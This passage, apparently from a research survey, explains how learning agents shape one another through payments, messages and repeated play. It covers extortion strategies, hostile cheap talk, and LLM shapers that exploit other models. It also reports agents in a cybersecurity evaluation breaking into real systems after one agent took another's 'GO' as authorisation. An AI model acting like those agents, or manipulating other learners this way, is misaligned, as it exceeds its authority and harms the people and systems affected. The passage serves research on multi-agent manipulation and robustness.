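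Payments between two LIO agents are less dangerous. If both pay and both cooperate, each gets −1 in its own reward, which is better than −2 even if the payments are worthless. So the learner in the lopsided pairing did badly partly because it had no incentive function of its own.

### Paying less than the work costs

Rewards of real value don't fully protect the learner either, because the agent giving them can reduce them once the learner has formed a habit. Yang and colleagues observed this in the room with the lever, where A1 used LIO and A2 was an ordinary learner. The pair's combined return came close to the maximum of 9, but A2's average total, including the rewards from A1, was between −1 and 0. A2 could have had 0 by doing nothing.

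According to the paper, A1 didn't need to keep its payments above 1 point because A2 experimented less and less as training went on. Once A2 favored pulling the lever, it rarely tried staying put, so it rarely found out that staying had become the better choice. A1's payment strategy fails the manipulation test as well as the fallback test. With a fixed offer, A1 would have to pay more than 1 point per pull, but it got the work for less by adjusting its payments to A2's learning.

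A variant of LIO that evaluated its rewards to A2 using the same episode in which it gave them, without waiting for A2's update, gave A2 more reward than necessary. The full method shaped A2 more accurately and gave less excess reward, so A2 would have been better off with the less accurate variant.

A learner that keeps experimenting is harder to underpay. In the symmetric Escape Room, the agents took random actions throughout training, at least 10% of the time in the two-player game and at least 30% in the three-player game, and the agents at the lever kept receiving payments until training ended. The researchers suggest that correct payments last when the recipient might still stop cooperating. Continued experimentation therefore works somewhat like an unintended threat to stop cooperating. A learner that deliberately holds out for more pay is in an even stronger position.

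### Gifts that stop

LIO builds in knowledge of how the recipient learns. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether ordinary learners would discover the use of payments without it. Ten agents collected apples from a shared orchard called Harvest, where apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby and never return to an area once it is bare. The agents could fire a beam that removed others from the game for 25 steps, and another that sent a gift of 1 point, split among the agents it reached. Lupu and Precup compared three rules for gifts:

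- Under the zero-sum rule, the giver lost as much as it gave.
- Under a fixed budget, each agent could give away 40 points an episode at no cost to itself.
- Under a replenishable budget, an agent earned 1 point to give away for every 2 apples it collected.

For a long period, agents without gifts stripped the orchard and everyone's return collapsed. Neither kind of budget prevented this. Under the zero-sum rule, the agents avoided the collapse and reached their best return nearly 2,000 episodes earlier.

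Only the zero-sum rule treats a gift as a transfer of income, but Lupu and Precup attribute its benefit mainly to agents learning to avoid giving, rather than to gifts encouraging restraint. Early in training the agents acted mostly at random, so they often gave by accident, and under the zero-sum rule they lost a point each time if anyone was in range. They learned to avoid this by removing nearby agents with the other beam. By the time the orchard was under pressure, they already aimed well enough to keep the number of harvesters down.

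Gifts may also have influenced the recipients. When Lupu and Precup switched off both beams and tested the agents at different stages of training, those trained under the zero-sum rule harvested more sustainably for a while but ended up greedy. The researchers attribute the temporary restraint to gifts that had encouraged it.

Deliberate gifts fell towards zero under all three rules, because an agent does better by keeping its points and accepting gifts from others. Lupu and Precup suggest that lasting generosity would require a way to identify cheats, who accept gifts and return nothing. Their agents looked alike and couldn't see each other's actions, so a giver couldn't tell which agents had earned a gift.

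*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) proves that in a game played once, zero-sum gifts create no new equilibrium in which no player randomizes. A player that chooses its gift at the same time as its move can't make the gift depend on what the other does, so it always does better to give nothing. Gifts can still help during training. In the Stag Hunt, a gift lowers the other hunter's risk in going for stag, and once both have learned to hunt stag, they no longer need gifts to continue. In repeated play, gifts can also create new equilibria in which one agent behaves well only as long as it receives them.

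### Why binding offers can fail

Broken promises explain some of these failures, but *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; final version 2005) shows that making promises binding isn't enough to prevent failure. In its model, two players know the game completely and can make any offer of the form "if we play these actions, I will pay you this much". The offers cost nothing to make, and a court or a posted bond enforces them. The players announce their offers at the same time and then play. Economists had widely believed that bargaining under such conditions would lead to the largest total payoff.

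Jackson and Wilkie's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma about paying for a public good. If both players contribute, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 0. If only one contributes, that player gets −1 and the other gets 4. Suppose each player offers the other 2 points for contributing. Contributing is then at least as good as not contributing, whatever the other player does, and both end up with 2.

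But neither player wants to make that offer when the other does. Suppose the column player has offered 2 points. The row player can instead offer slightly more than 1 point for every contribution that either of them makes. If the row player contributed, it would then have to hand back more than half of what the column player offers it, so it no longer has a reason to contribute. The column player, however, now gains slightly by contributing alone. As a result, the row player does not contribute and gets almost 3 points instead of 2, while the column player gets almost nothing.

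The general result uses what Jackson and Wilkie call a solo payoff, roughly the most a player can secure when it alone can make offers. They prove that an outcome can last only if each player gets at least its solo payoff. In the example, each solo payoff is 3, because a player can pay the other 1 point to contribute and keep the remaining 3 of its 4 points. The two players can't both get 3 when the largest total is 4, so any equilibrium is inefficient and involves choosing offers at random.

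An LIO agent paired with an ordinary learner is in this solo position. With Yang and colleagues' payoffs, it can defect for 0 and pay the learner just over 1, so its solo payoff is about −1. The learner gets only slightly more than its fallback payoff of −2, and the LIO agent takes almost the whole gain.

When both sides can make offers, the solo payoff of −1 equals what each gets from mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation only just meets Jackson and Wilkie's condition. With the more common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it does not meet the condition. A player could defect for 5, pay the other 1 and keep 4, which is more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. In general, mutual cooperation can survive only if $T - R$, the gain from defecting on a cooperator, is no larger than $P - S$, the loss from cooperating with a defector. The success of two LIO agents in one version of the game is therefore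 weak evidence that they would succeed in others.

The comparison isn't exact, because LIO agents learn their payments gradually and can't tie them to their own moves. Jackson and Wilkie note that earlier economists who restricted offers in similar ways did find efficient outcomes. According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, players who take turns making offers can also preserve more efficient equilibria than players who make them simultaneously.

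Binding offers of payment can even eliminate a good equilibrium that a game already has. Jackson and Wilkie describe a game in which both players can settle on 2 points each without any payments. Once offers are possible, that equilibrium no longer survives, because each player could secure 3 points by paying the other to move to a different outcome.

More recent evidence is more encouraging, though it concerns payments that the players agree on rather than one-sided offers. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six language models play four social dilemmas, games in which self-interest undermines the common good. Without contracts or other remedies, the models defected throughout. Contracts in which the players agreed on payments between them were among the most effective remedies. Such an agreement is harder to turn against the other player than a one-sided offer is.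 The payoffs in their Prisoner's Dilemma were also 3, 2, 1 and 0, which again only just meet Jackson and Wilkie's condition.

### When the payoffs change

The minimum reward needed to induce cooperation depends on the scale of the game's payoffs. If every payoff in Yang and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma were four times as large, the learner would lose 4 points by cooperating, and an LIO agent whose rewards were capped at 3 points could never offset that loss. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested LIO in games whose rewards grew, shrank or fluctuated during training while the dilemma stayed the same. LIO agents kept cooperating in a four-player coin-collecting game, but their cooperation dropped significantly in the other games.

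Their alternative, DRIVE, sets incentives from the difference between two agents' rewards, so the incentives scale with the game's rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbour. The neighbour subtracts it from its own average reward and sends back the difference. The sender adds the difference to its training reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. If a defector earning 0 faces a cooperator averaging −3, the difference is −3. The defector then learns from −3 and the cooperator from 0, as if they had swapped payoffs, which makes cooperation the better choice for both. In 20 runs per experiment, DRIVE agents kept cooperating under three of the four patterns of change and recovered quickly from dips in cooperation under the fourth.

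All of this relies on agents reporting honestly, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could punish agents that had done nothing wrong. Suppose both players cooperate and each receives −1. The honest difference is 0, but a neighbour that replies −5 cuts the other agent's training reward to −6, which trains it not to cooperate. An LIO agent could not do this directly because the rewards it gives are never negative.

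A defector can also avoid the penalty by not sending its reward. Altmann and colleagues argue that this gives the defector no stable advantage. That is plausible against another learner, because a partner that keeps earning −3 will eventually start to defect too. It is less plausible if the defector can choose when to withhold the reward, or if its partner has stopped learning.

DRIVE also changes only what the agents learn from. The defector's own reward is still 0, so its principal would prefer an agent that ignores the penalty. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that when independent, self-interested developers build the agents, methods are unlikely to help if they require every agent to use the same learning algorithm or if they modify the agents' objectives. Such a developer might well install the half of a payment scheme that lets its agent influence others and leave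 out the half that lets others influence its agent.

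## Messages from a partner with a different goal

A shaper that can't or won't pay the learner can still send it messages. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't reduce the sender's payoff, commits nobody to anything and can't be verified. Since a false message is as easy to send as a true one, the learner can judge it only by asking what the sender would gain from sending it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such messages can convey when the two sides want different things.

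### Why a biased sender can't be fully honest

In their model, the sender (here the shaper) observes a number $\omega$, called the state, and sends a message about it. The receiver (here the learner) can't see the state and chooses an action $a$. In the standard version, both sides lose the square of the distance between the action and the one they wanted:

$$U_R = -(a-\omega)^2, \qquad U_S = -(a-\omega-b)^2.$$

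The receiver wants the action to match the state, and the sender wants it to exceed the state by $b$, the sender's bias. For example, a merchant who knows how much fertiliser a field needs might want the farmer to buy a little more than that.

Suppose $b$ is 0.1 and the receiver believes every report. When the state is 0.4, the sender reports 0.5 and gets the action it wants. A receiver that expects this will subtract 0.1 from each report, but then the sender does better by reporting 0.6, so the receiver should subtract 0.2, and so on. Whenever the receiver acts on exact numbers, the sender has a reason to inflate them.

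Vague messages avoid this problem because they rule out small exaggerations. If the sender can say only "low" or "high", and "high" would lead to an action far above what it wants, it prefers to say "low" when the state is low. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium, the sender divides the possible states into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true one. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected some statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem was right.

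### How bias limits what the sender can say

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, set out the case in which every state between 0 and 1 is equally likely. On learning the interval, the receiver chooses its midpoint. If the true state is exactly on the border between two intervals, the sender must be indifferent between the two midpoints, so the action it wants must be halfway between them. With two intervals and a border at $t$, the midpoints are $t/2$ and $(1+t)/2$, and therefore

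$$t + b = \tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{t}{2} + \tfrac{1+t}{2}\Big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \tfrac12 - 2b.$$

At a bias of 0.1, the border is at 0.3, and the receiver chooses 0.15 or 0.65. A sender that sees a state of 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both of those actions. At a bias of 0.25, the border reaches 0, so the sender would always say "high" and the receiver would learn nothing from the message.

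With more than two intervals, the same condition makes each interval $4b$ longer than the one below it. If the first has length $\ell_1$, the lengths of $N$ intervals add up to $N\ell_1 + 2N(N-1)b$, which must equal 1. Since $\ell_1$ has to be positive, $N$ intervals are possible only if

$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1.$$

A receiver that ignores the sender does best by always choosing 0.5, which gives an expected loss of 1/12. The last column below, calculated from the interval lengths, shows the receiver's expected loss as a share of that 1/12.

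| Bias $b$ | Most intervals possible | Borders | Receiver's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 4% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 16% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 32% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 37% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 100% |

The receiver can trust the sender less as their goals diverge, and credible communication ends once the bias reaches a quarter of the range. Messages are most precise at the low end, where a report goes against the sender's wish for a higher action. The receiver passes the fallback test at every bias, because it interprets each message correctly and never does worse on average than it would by ignoring the sender.

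The sender also loses when the receiver doesn't believe it. At a bias of 0.1, the sender's expected loss would be 0.01 if the receiver knew the state, but in equilibrium it is about 0.041. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under further assumptions, before the sender sees the state both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. But there is always another equilibrium in which the sender's messages mean nothing and the receiver ignores them, so a small bias allows trust but doesn't guarantee it.

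### When the receiver misjudges the sender

These results assume that the receiver knows the bias and works out what each message means in equilibrium. A credulous receiver, which believes every number it is sent, takes the sender's preferred action and loses $b^2$ each time. At a bias of 0.1 this is 0.01, about a third of what the sophisticated receiver loses, because a sender that is always believed has no reason to be vague. Once the bias is above about 0.29, $b^2$ exceeds 1/12, the expected loss from ignoring the sender, so the credulous receiver would do better to ignore it, but a receiver that doesn't know the bias can't tell whether it is above that threshold.

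People don't play the equilibrium exactly either. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises experiments in which human senders reveal more than the theory predicts, while receivers sometimes give biased messages too much weight and sometimes too little.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight language models as senders. They told each model the state, the bias and the payoffs, then asked it for a single message. The models mostly reported the state plus the bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The receiver was a statistical program fitted to earlier messages and the true states behind them. It could therefore subtract the bias, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating.

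The experiment doesn't establish that the models are honest. Being vague with this receiver would have left them worse off than being transparent, so the results don't show what they would do if vagueness served them better. They may be capable of strategic vagueness. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias.

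A sender that learns from experience may not settle into an equilibrium. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, trained a sender by reinforcement learning against a receiver that always gave the best response to the sender's current policy. They proved that with any bias above a small threshold, the sender's language never stabilizes. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used the same message for a group of high states. For lower states, it kept switching to messages that had previously meant a slightly higher state, and the receiver kept reinterpreting them. Both sides still did better than in the best equilibrium.

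That receiver knew the sender's policy at every step, which an ordinary learner does not. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver would get less information if it adapted more slowly than the sender. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, found that the sender's messages can become less informative when the receiver also has private information about the state, so a receiver's own evidence may help it less than expected.

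### Persuasion by a sender that can commit

In Crawford and Sobel's model, a sender that could commit to honesty would want to, and both sides would gain. But commitment doesn't always help the receiver. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants to decide correctly. Both start out believing there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate (for example, which witnesses to call or which forensic tests to order) and must then report the full result truthfully.

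The prosecutor's best investigation returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge hears "guilty" with probability $0.3 + 0.7 \times 3/7 = 0.6$. Half of the defendants reported as guilty are guilty, which is just enough for her to be willing to convict.

| Investigation | Convictions | Judge decides correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals nothing | 0% | 70% |
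| Reveals everything | 30% | 100% |
| Best for the prosecutor | 60% | 70% |

The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and she is still right to follow its result. But she decides correctly no more often than if she had ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone. (The last column follows from the other figures.) The prosecutor's signal therefore only just passes the fallback test, and he gets the whole benefit. If he could say whatever he liked after seeing the result, he would always say "guilty", and the judge would learn nothing and acquit.

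Kamenica and Gentzkow also found that closer preferences can reduce communication, the reverse of what happens in Crawford and Sobel's model. Suppose the judge were willing to convict at a 40% probability of guilt instead of 50%, which would bring her preferences closer to the prosecutor's. He could then choose an investigation that returned "guilty" 75% of the time, and she would learn less from each such report. So a learner can't assume that a better-aligned partner will reveal more unless it knows whether the partner can commit.

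Many real senders can commit only partly. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank sometimes publishes its official report and sometimes a message chosen by the political leader, and a firm has to decide how much to invest without knowing which it has read. In all of these models the receiver updates its beliefs correctly. A sender has different opportunities when the receiver instead follows a regret-minimising learning rule.

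### Messages that disrupt learning

A receiver that reasons correctly can always ignore a useless message, but a neural network has to learn to ignore it. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) showed that a hostile sender can exploit this. The learner could see the full state of its environment, so it didn't need any messages. The sender could only attach extra numbers to each observation, which didn't affect the rewards or the environment's dynamics. It chose these numbers from the current state alone, using a rule that stayed fixed throughout the learner's training, and it couldn't see the learner's actions or parameters.

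The researchers improved the sender's rule between training runs. They trained new learners from scratch under slightly different rules and moved towards those that best served the sender's objective. A hostile sender tried to minimise the learner's average reward over all of training, and a friendly one tried to maximise it. The four tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, controlling a pendulum, reaching for a target with a robot arm, and playing a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout.

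Learners that received the hostile messages did far worse than learners that received random messages or only zeros. The friendly messages helped learners improve faster. In the pole task, the researchers found evidence that the hostile messages worked by making updates from the early part of an episode interfere with updates from the later part. With the friendly sender, the two sets of updates supported each other.

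The equilibrium argument doesn't protect such a learner, because the harm doesn't depend on what the learner believes about the sender. The network uses the same parameters to process the state and the message, so an update made in one state can change its behaviour in another. Lu and colleagues proved that a learner with a separate table entry for each combination of state and message is unaffected if its initial policy treats all messages alike. They also proved that any learner guaranteed to find the best policy in an ordinary environment will still find one here, though perhaps much more slowly. The messages therefore pass the policy test, as potential-based shaping does, but with limited training the learner can still earn less than its fallback payoff.

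Lu and colleagues also tested a sender that updated its messages while the learner was training. This sender had more freedom, since it could randomise its messages and train directly against the learner's current policy. But it did less damage than the sender with the long timescale, and the learner eventually learned to ignore it. The researchers attribute the difference to its failure to account for how the learner's policy would develop over the long run.

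In another experiment, the sender's messages during training made the learner respond to different messages afterwards. A sender with its own goal could then steer the trained learner almost as well as an agent that controlled the task directly. This fails the manipulation test because the sender benefits from changing its messages once training ends.

These were small simulated tasks, and the sender needed a lot of practice. In the pole task, it practised on more than eight million learners, all trained with the same algorithm. A real sender may not have enough similar learners to practise on. But the learner's developers can't assume an input is harmless just because it is irrelevant to the task. Lu and colleagues recommend removing inputs that outsiders could control, but note that these are hard to identify without knowledge of the task.

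### Language models that take advice

Language-model agents often receive advice after training, when it can change their decisions but not their parameters. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six recent models handle advice from an agent whose goal they don't know. The models had to find a safe download among risky websites, pick the best deal from online listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. The advice came from another language model that knew the right answer and was told either to help or to mislead them.

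Without advice, the models succeeded about 71% of the time on average. Helpful advice raised this to about 91%, and harmful advice lowered it to about 31%. Models that did well on a task alone were not reliably better at resisting harmful advice. At these average rates, a model that trusts advisers this way does better than one that ignores them only if fewer than about a third of its advisers are harmful.

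The models could often tell good advice from bad when asked. Robinson and colleagues had them rate the suggested action from −1 (against the goal) to 1 (best for the goal), and the average was 0.54 for helpful advice and −0.47 for harmful. The researchers conclude that the models could assess the advice but trusted their adviser too readily. That fits the ratings, although asking for a rating may have made the models look more carefully.

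Warning the models in their instructions that the advice might be manipulative raised their success rate under harmful advice by about 18 percentage points. A more elaborate system, which rated each suggested action without seeing the adviser's arguments and kept a running estimate of the adviser's usefulness, raised it by about 36 points. But that system also lowered success under helpful advice by about 17 points. The models then succeeded about 67% of the time with harmful advice and 74% with helpful advice, compared with 71% with no advice, so the system removed most of the benefit of helpful advice along with most of the damage from harmful advice. Checking advice against its results could in principle separate good advisers from bad ones, but this system received no feedback from the environment.

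An adviser's description of itself cannot replace such evidence. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) notes that claims about a source take no effort to make and carry little information when the source's interests may differ from the listener's. Robinson and colleagues give an example from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared message board, and the first took this as authorisation and ran the unauthorised code.

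## Steering a learner through play alone

In a repeated game, the learner's payoff from each action depends partly on the other player's moves. A shaper can therefore reward and punish the learner through its own moves, without sending it anything.

### A fixed strategy that enforces an unequal split

Theorists had generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an unfair division in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that such strategies exist. An extortioner needs to remember only the last round, and its strategy enforces the relation

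$$s_X - P = \chi\,(s_Y - P),$$

where $s_X$ is the extortioner's average payoff per round over a long game, $s_Y$ is the other player's, and $P$ is the payoff for mutual defection. The extortioner chooses the extortion factor $\chi$, a number above 1. The relation holds whatever the other player does, even if that player remembers the whole game.

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one strategy that enforces a factor of 3 has these rules:

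- After both players cooperated, cooperate with probability 11/13.
- After cooperating against a defector, cooperate with probability 1/2.
- After defecting against a cooperator, cooperate with probability 7/26.
- After both players defected, defect.

Press and Dyson derived the relation with determinants, but it also follows from counting how often the extortioner changes its move. Over a long game, the extortioner switches from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, give or take one.

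| Last round | Chance that the extortioner switches | Extortioner's gain over $P$ | Other player's gain over $P$ | Extortioner's gain minus 3 times the other's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 4/26, to defecting | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 13/26, to defecting | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26, to cooperating | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

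The numbers in the last column are 26 times the extortioner's chances of switching, with a minus sign for switches to defecting. The extortioner switches equally often in each direction, so the last column averages zero over the game, which makes the extortioner's average gain three times the other player's. The other player can change how often each row occurs, but the switches still balance.

If the victim always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. The victim then averages 21/11, or about 1.91, and the extortioner averages 41/11, or about 3.73. Their gains over mutual defection are 0.91 and 2.73. A higher factor raises the extortioner's best payoff towards 13/3, or about 4.33, but lowers the victim's towards 1, where the victim no longer has a reason to cooperate.

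A related family of strategies fixes the other player's average payoff at any chosen value between $P$ and $R$, whatever that player does. Press and Dyson point out that a shaper could vary this value slowly to reward any behaviour it liked, such as an arbitrary pattern in the learner's last 1,000 moves. This comes close to writing directly to the learner's reward channel, although the shaper can't move the learner's average payoff outside that range.

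### Why a payoff-improving learner complies

Always cooperating is the best reply to extortion, so a learner that keeps adjusting its policy towards higher payoffs tends to end up there.

Suppose the learner starts by always defecting, so both players get 1 point a round. The first change that raises its score is to cooperate occasionally after mutual defection. The learner loses 1 point in the round when it cooperates, but the extortioner cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26. If it does, it keeps cooperating with probability 1/2 in each round after that. The learner gains 4 points each time it defects against a cooperating extortioner, so on average it gets back 28/13 points, or about 2.15. The net gain of 15/13 points agrees with Press and Dyson's general formula.

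A learner that heavily discounts the future won't take this step, because the loss comes before the gain. By the same calculation, a learner will take it only if its discount factor is above about 0.63. The learners in this section's experiments weight later rounds heavily enough for the argument to apply.

Every path of small improvements that Press and Dyson tried led to full cooperation, though they did not prove that all such paths do. In one set of ten runs with an extortion factor of 5, the learner always ended with a score of about 1.59 and the extortioner with about 3.94.

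Extortion passes both the manipulation test and the fallback test. The extortioner gains its advantage by committing first to one strategy, which it keeps throughout. A player that worked out its best reply in advance would comply just as a learner does.

However, the extortioner's commitment has to be real. Press and Dyson compare the situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and, as they put it, "gone to lunch", the learner only hurts itself by refusing to cooperate. Refusing can be worthwhile if the extortioner is watching and may settle for less. *Outlearning extortioners* considers this second case and argues that "unbending" strategies can push play towards fairness.

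### People who refuse

Human players often refuse to comply. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against a computer program, for payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0 euro cents. The students did not know that their partner was a program or how long the game would last. Half faced extortion, with a factor of either 3 or 1.5. The other half faced generous strategies, which also enforce a linear relation between the players' payoffs but use the payoff for mutual cooperation as the baseline. When the players earn less than that baseline, the generous program falls further below it than the student does.

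A student would earn the most on average by always cooperating with any of the four programs. Students cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with the generous programs but in only 34.2% with the extortioners. The program with a factor of 3 averaged 19.2 cents a round, about half of the 37.3 cents it would have earned from a student who always cooperated. Both generous programs earned over 23 cents a round.

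Students also lost money by refusing to cooperate. Against the stronger extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated.

Perhaps 60 rounds were too few for the students to discover that cooperating earned them more. Hilbe and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference, because the generous programs were equally complex and offered similar financial incentives to cooperate. More than half of the participants also said that equality had affected their decisions. But the generous programs opened by cooperating and always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation, which may have made the benefit of cooperating easier to learn.

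*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite ranking for longer games in which people knew they were playing a computer. Once they had learned the game, they cooperated with extortionate and generous programs at similar rates, and the extortionate programs earned more. This fits the comparison with the ultimatum game, since punishing a program that will never change its strategy achieves nothing.

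People also try to extort each other. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts broke down cooperation. Having more power than the other player also helps. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, the more powerful players earned an average of 27.1 cents if they extorted and 22.1 cents if they didn't. Their partners earned 16.1 cents when extorted and 22.1 cents otherwise.

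A naive learner resembles the people who knew they were playing a computer. It has no preference for fairness and treats the shaper's strategy as fixed, so it never refuses in the hope of better terms.

### Shaping the next update

Somebody has to work out an extortioner's strategy in advance. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced LOLA, a method in which an agent learns how to influence the other player while both are training.

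A naive learner with policy parameters $\theta^1$ tries to increase $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$, its expected return given the other player's current parameters $\theta^2$. A LOLA agent tries to increase

$$V^1(\theta^1,\;\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

This is its expected return after the other player has made one naive update with learning rate $\eta$. The update $\Delta\theta^2$ depends on $\theta^1$, because the LOLA agent's behaviour affects which actions pay for the other player. The direction of improvement therefore has two parts:

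$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 \;+\; \big(\nabla_{\theta^1}\Delta\theta^2\big)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1,$$

with both derivatives of $V^1$ taken at the other player's updated parameters. The first part is what a naive learner would follow if it knew those parameters. The second measures how far a change in the LOLA agent's play would alter the other player's update, multiplied by what that alteration is worth to the LOLA agent. LIO applies the same chain rule to payments.

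Whether the second part can help depends on memory. In Yang and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma without memory, the other player always scores 1 point less by cooperating than by defecting, so the LOLA agent can't change the other player's update and the second part is zero.

If the players remember the last round, the LOLA agent can cooperate more often after the other player cooperates and less often after it defects. This makes cooperation worthwhile for the other player, so its next update moves its policy towards cooperating. A naive agent would learn to respond this way only if doing so increased its return against the other player's current policy.

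Over 50 training runs of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LOLA agents usually learned to play tit-for-tat, whereas two naive learners typically end in mutual defection. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) notes that the LOLA agents reached the best joint outcome even though each pursued only its own reward.

LOLA has several weaknesses as a shaper. It needs to know the other player's payoffs and parameters, or estimate the parameters from that player's moves. It assumes a learning rate that may be wrong. It also assumes the other player is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent acts as if it could shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped itself. Two LOLA agents can then move away from a stable outcome that ordinary learners would keep.

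A LOLA agent also looks only one update ahead, so it can't plan to teach a learner to cooperate over fifty updates and then benefit from that cooperation.

### Shaping over many updates

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, built a shaper called M-FOS that can make such plans. (The same researchers developed the hostile sender in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*.) They treat the learner's whole course of training as one larger game, in which each step is a full episode of the original game:

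1. The shaper observes the policies that both players used in the last episode and picks its own policy for the next one.
2. The two players play the episode, and the shaper's return in it becomes its reward for this step.
3. The learner updates its policy, and the cycle repeats.

In the two-action games, this continued for 100 steps. Training then restarted with new random policies for both players. An ordinary learning method, such as PPO or a genetic algorithm, adjusted the shaper to maximise its total reward over all 100 steps. The shaper could therefore accept a bad episode early if it made the learner more useful later. It also needed no formula for the learner's updates, because it learned by trial and error how learners responded.

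M-FOS learned to extort naive learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without being instructed to. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), it first played tit-for-tat to encourage cooperation, and it earned more than the mutual-cooperation payoff against every opponent in the comparison, including LOLA. LOLA accounts for its opponent's learning, but this did not protect it. It is designed for a naive opponent whose next update it can influence, which M-FOS was not.

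Lu and colleagues describe these results as exploitation, although extortion is not exploitation in the narrower sense used here.

Two M-FOS agents can learn to cooperate if they face their training opponents in the right order. Each agent first trained against naive learners, which the researchers gradually replaced with other M-FOS agents. The pairs learned something like tit-for-tat and scored higher than pairs of LOLA agents. Without this schedule, the outcome would have depended heavily on the agents' starting policies.

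M-FOS also worked in the Coin Game, where two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but the other player loses 2 if the coin matches their own colour. If both players take every coin they can, each averages 0. M-FOS led a naive partner away from this outcome and towards cooperation.

### Language models that shape a learner

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models in a method called ShapeLLM. Both players used gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model with about two billion parameters, and trained with PPO. The learner updated after every 20-round episode, and the shaper updated after each trial of five episodes. Five games ran in parallel.

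The learner's prompt described the game and gave the moves of the last round. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of each outcome since the start of the trial, such as how often both players had cooperated. The shaper never saw the learner's parameters or update rule, but it could follow changes in the learner's behaviour through these counts. Both models answered with a single token and were penalised for any token other than the two permitted moves.

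After 200 to 300 epochs of training, each pair played 100 test games. The table shows the average payoffs per round. The last column shows the learner's payoff in the outcome that is best for the shaper.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Learner | Learner's payoff in the shaper's best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 | −1 |
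| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 | 4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with altered shaper payoffs | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 | 3 |

The pairs with a shaper were trained from five random seeds in every game. In all five games, the shaper earned at least 98% of the highest payoff available to it, and the learner ended close to the figure in the last column.

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper's behaviour changed in three phases. At first it cooperated often, then sharply reduced its cooperation. It then cooperated at a steady rate, which kept the learner cooperating. Finally, it slowly reduced its cooperation until it defected almost all the time while the learner still cooperated.

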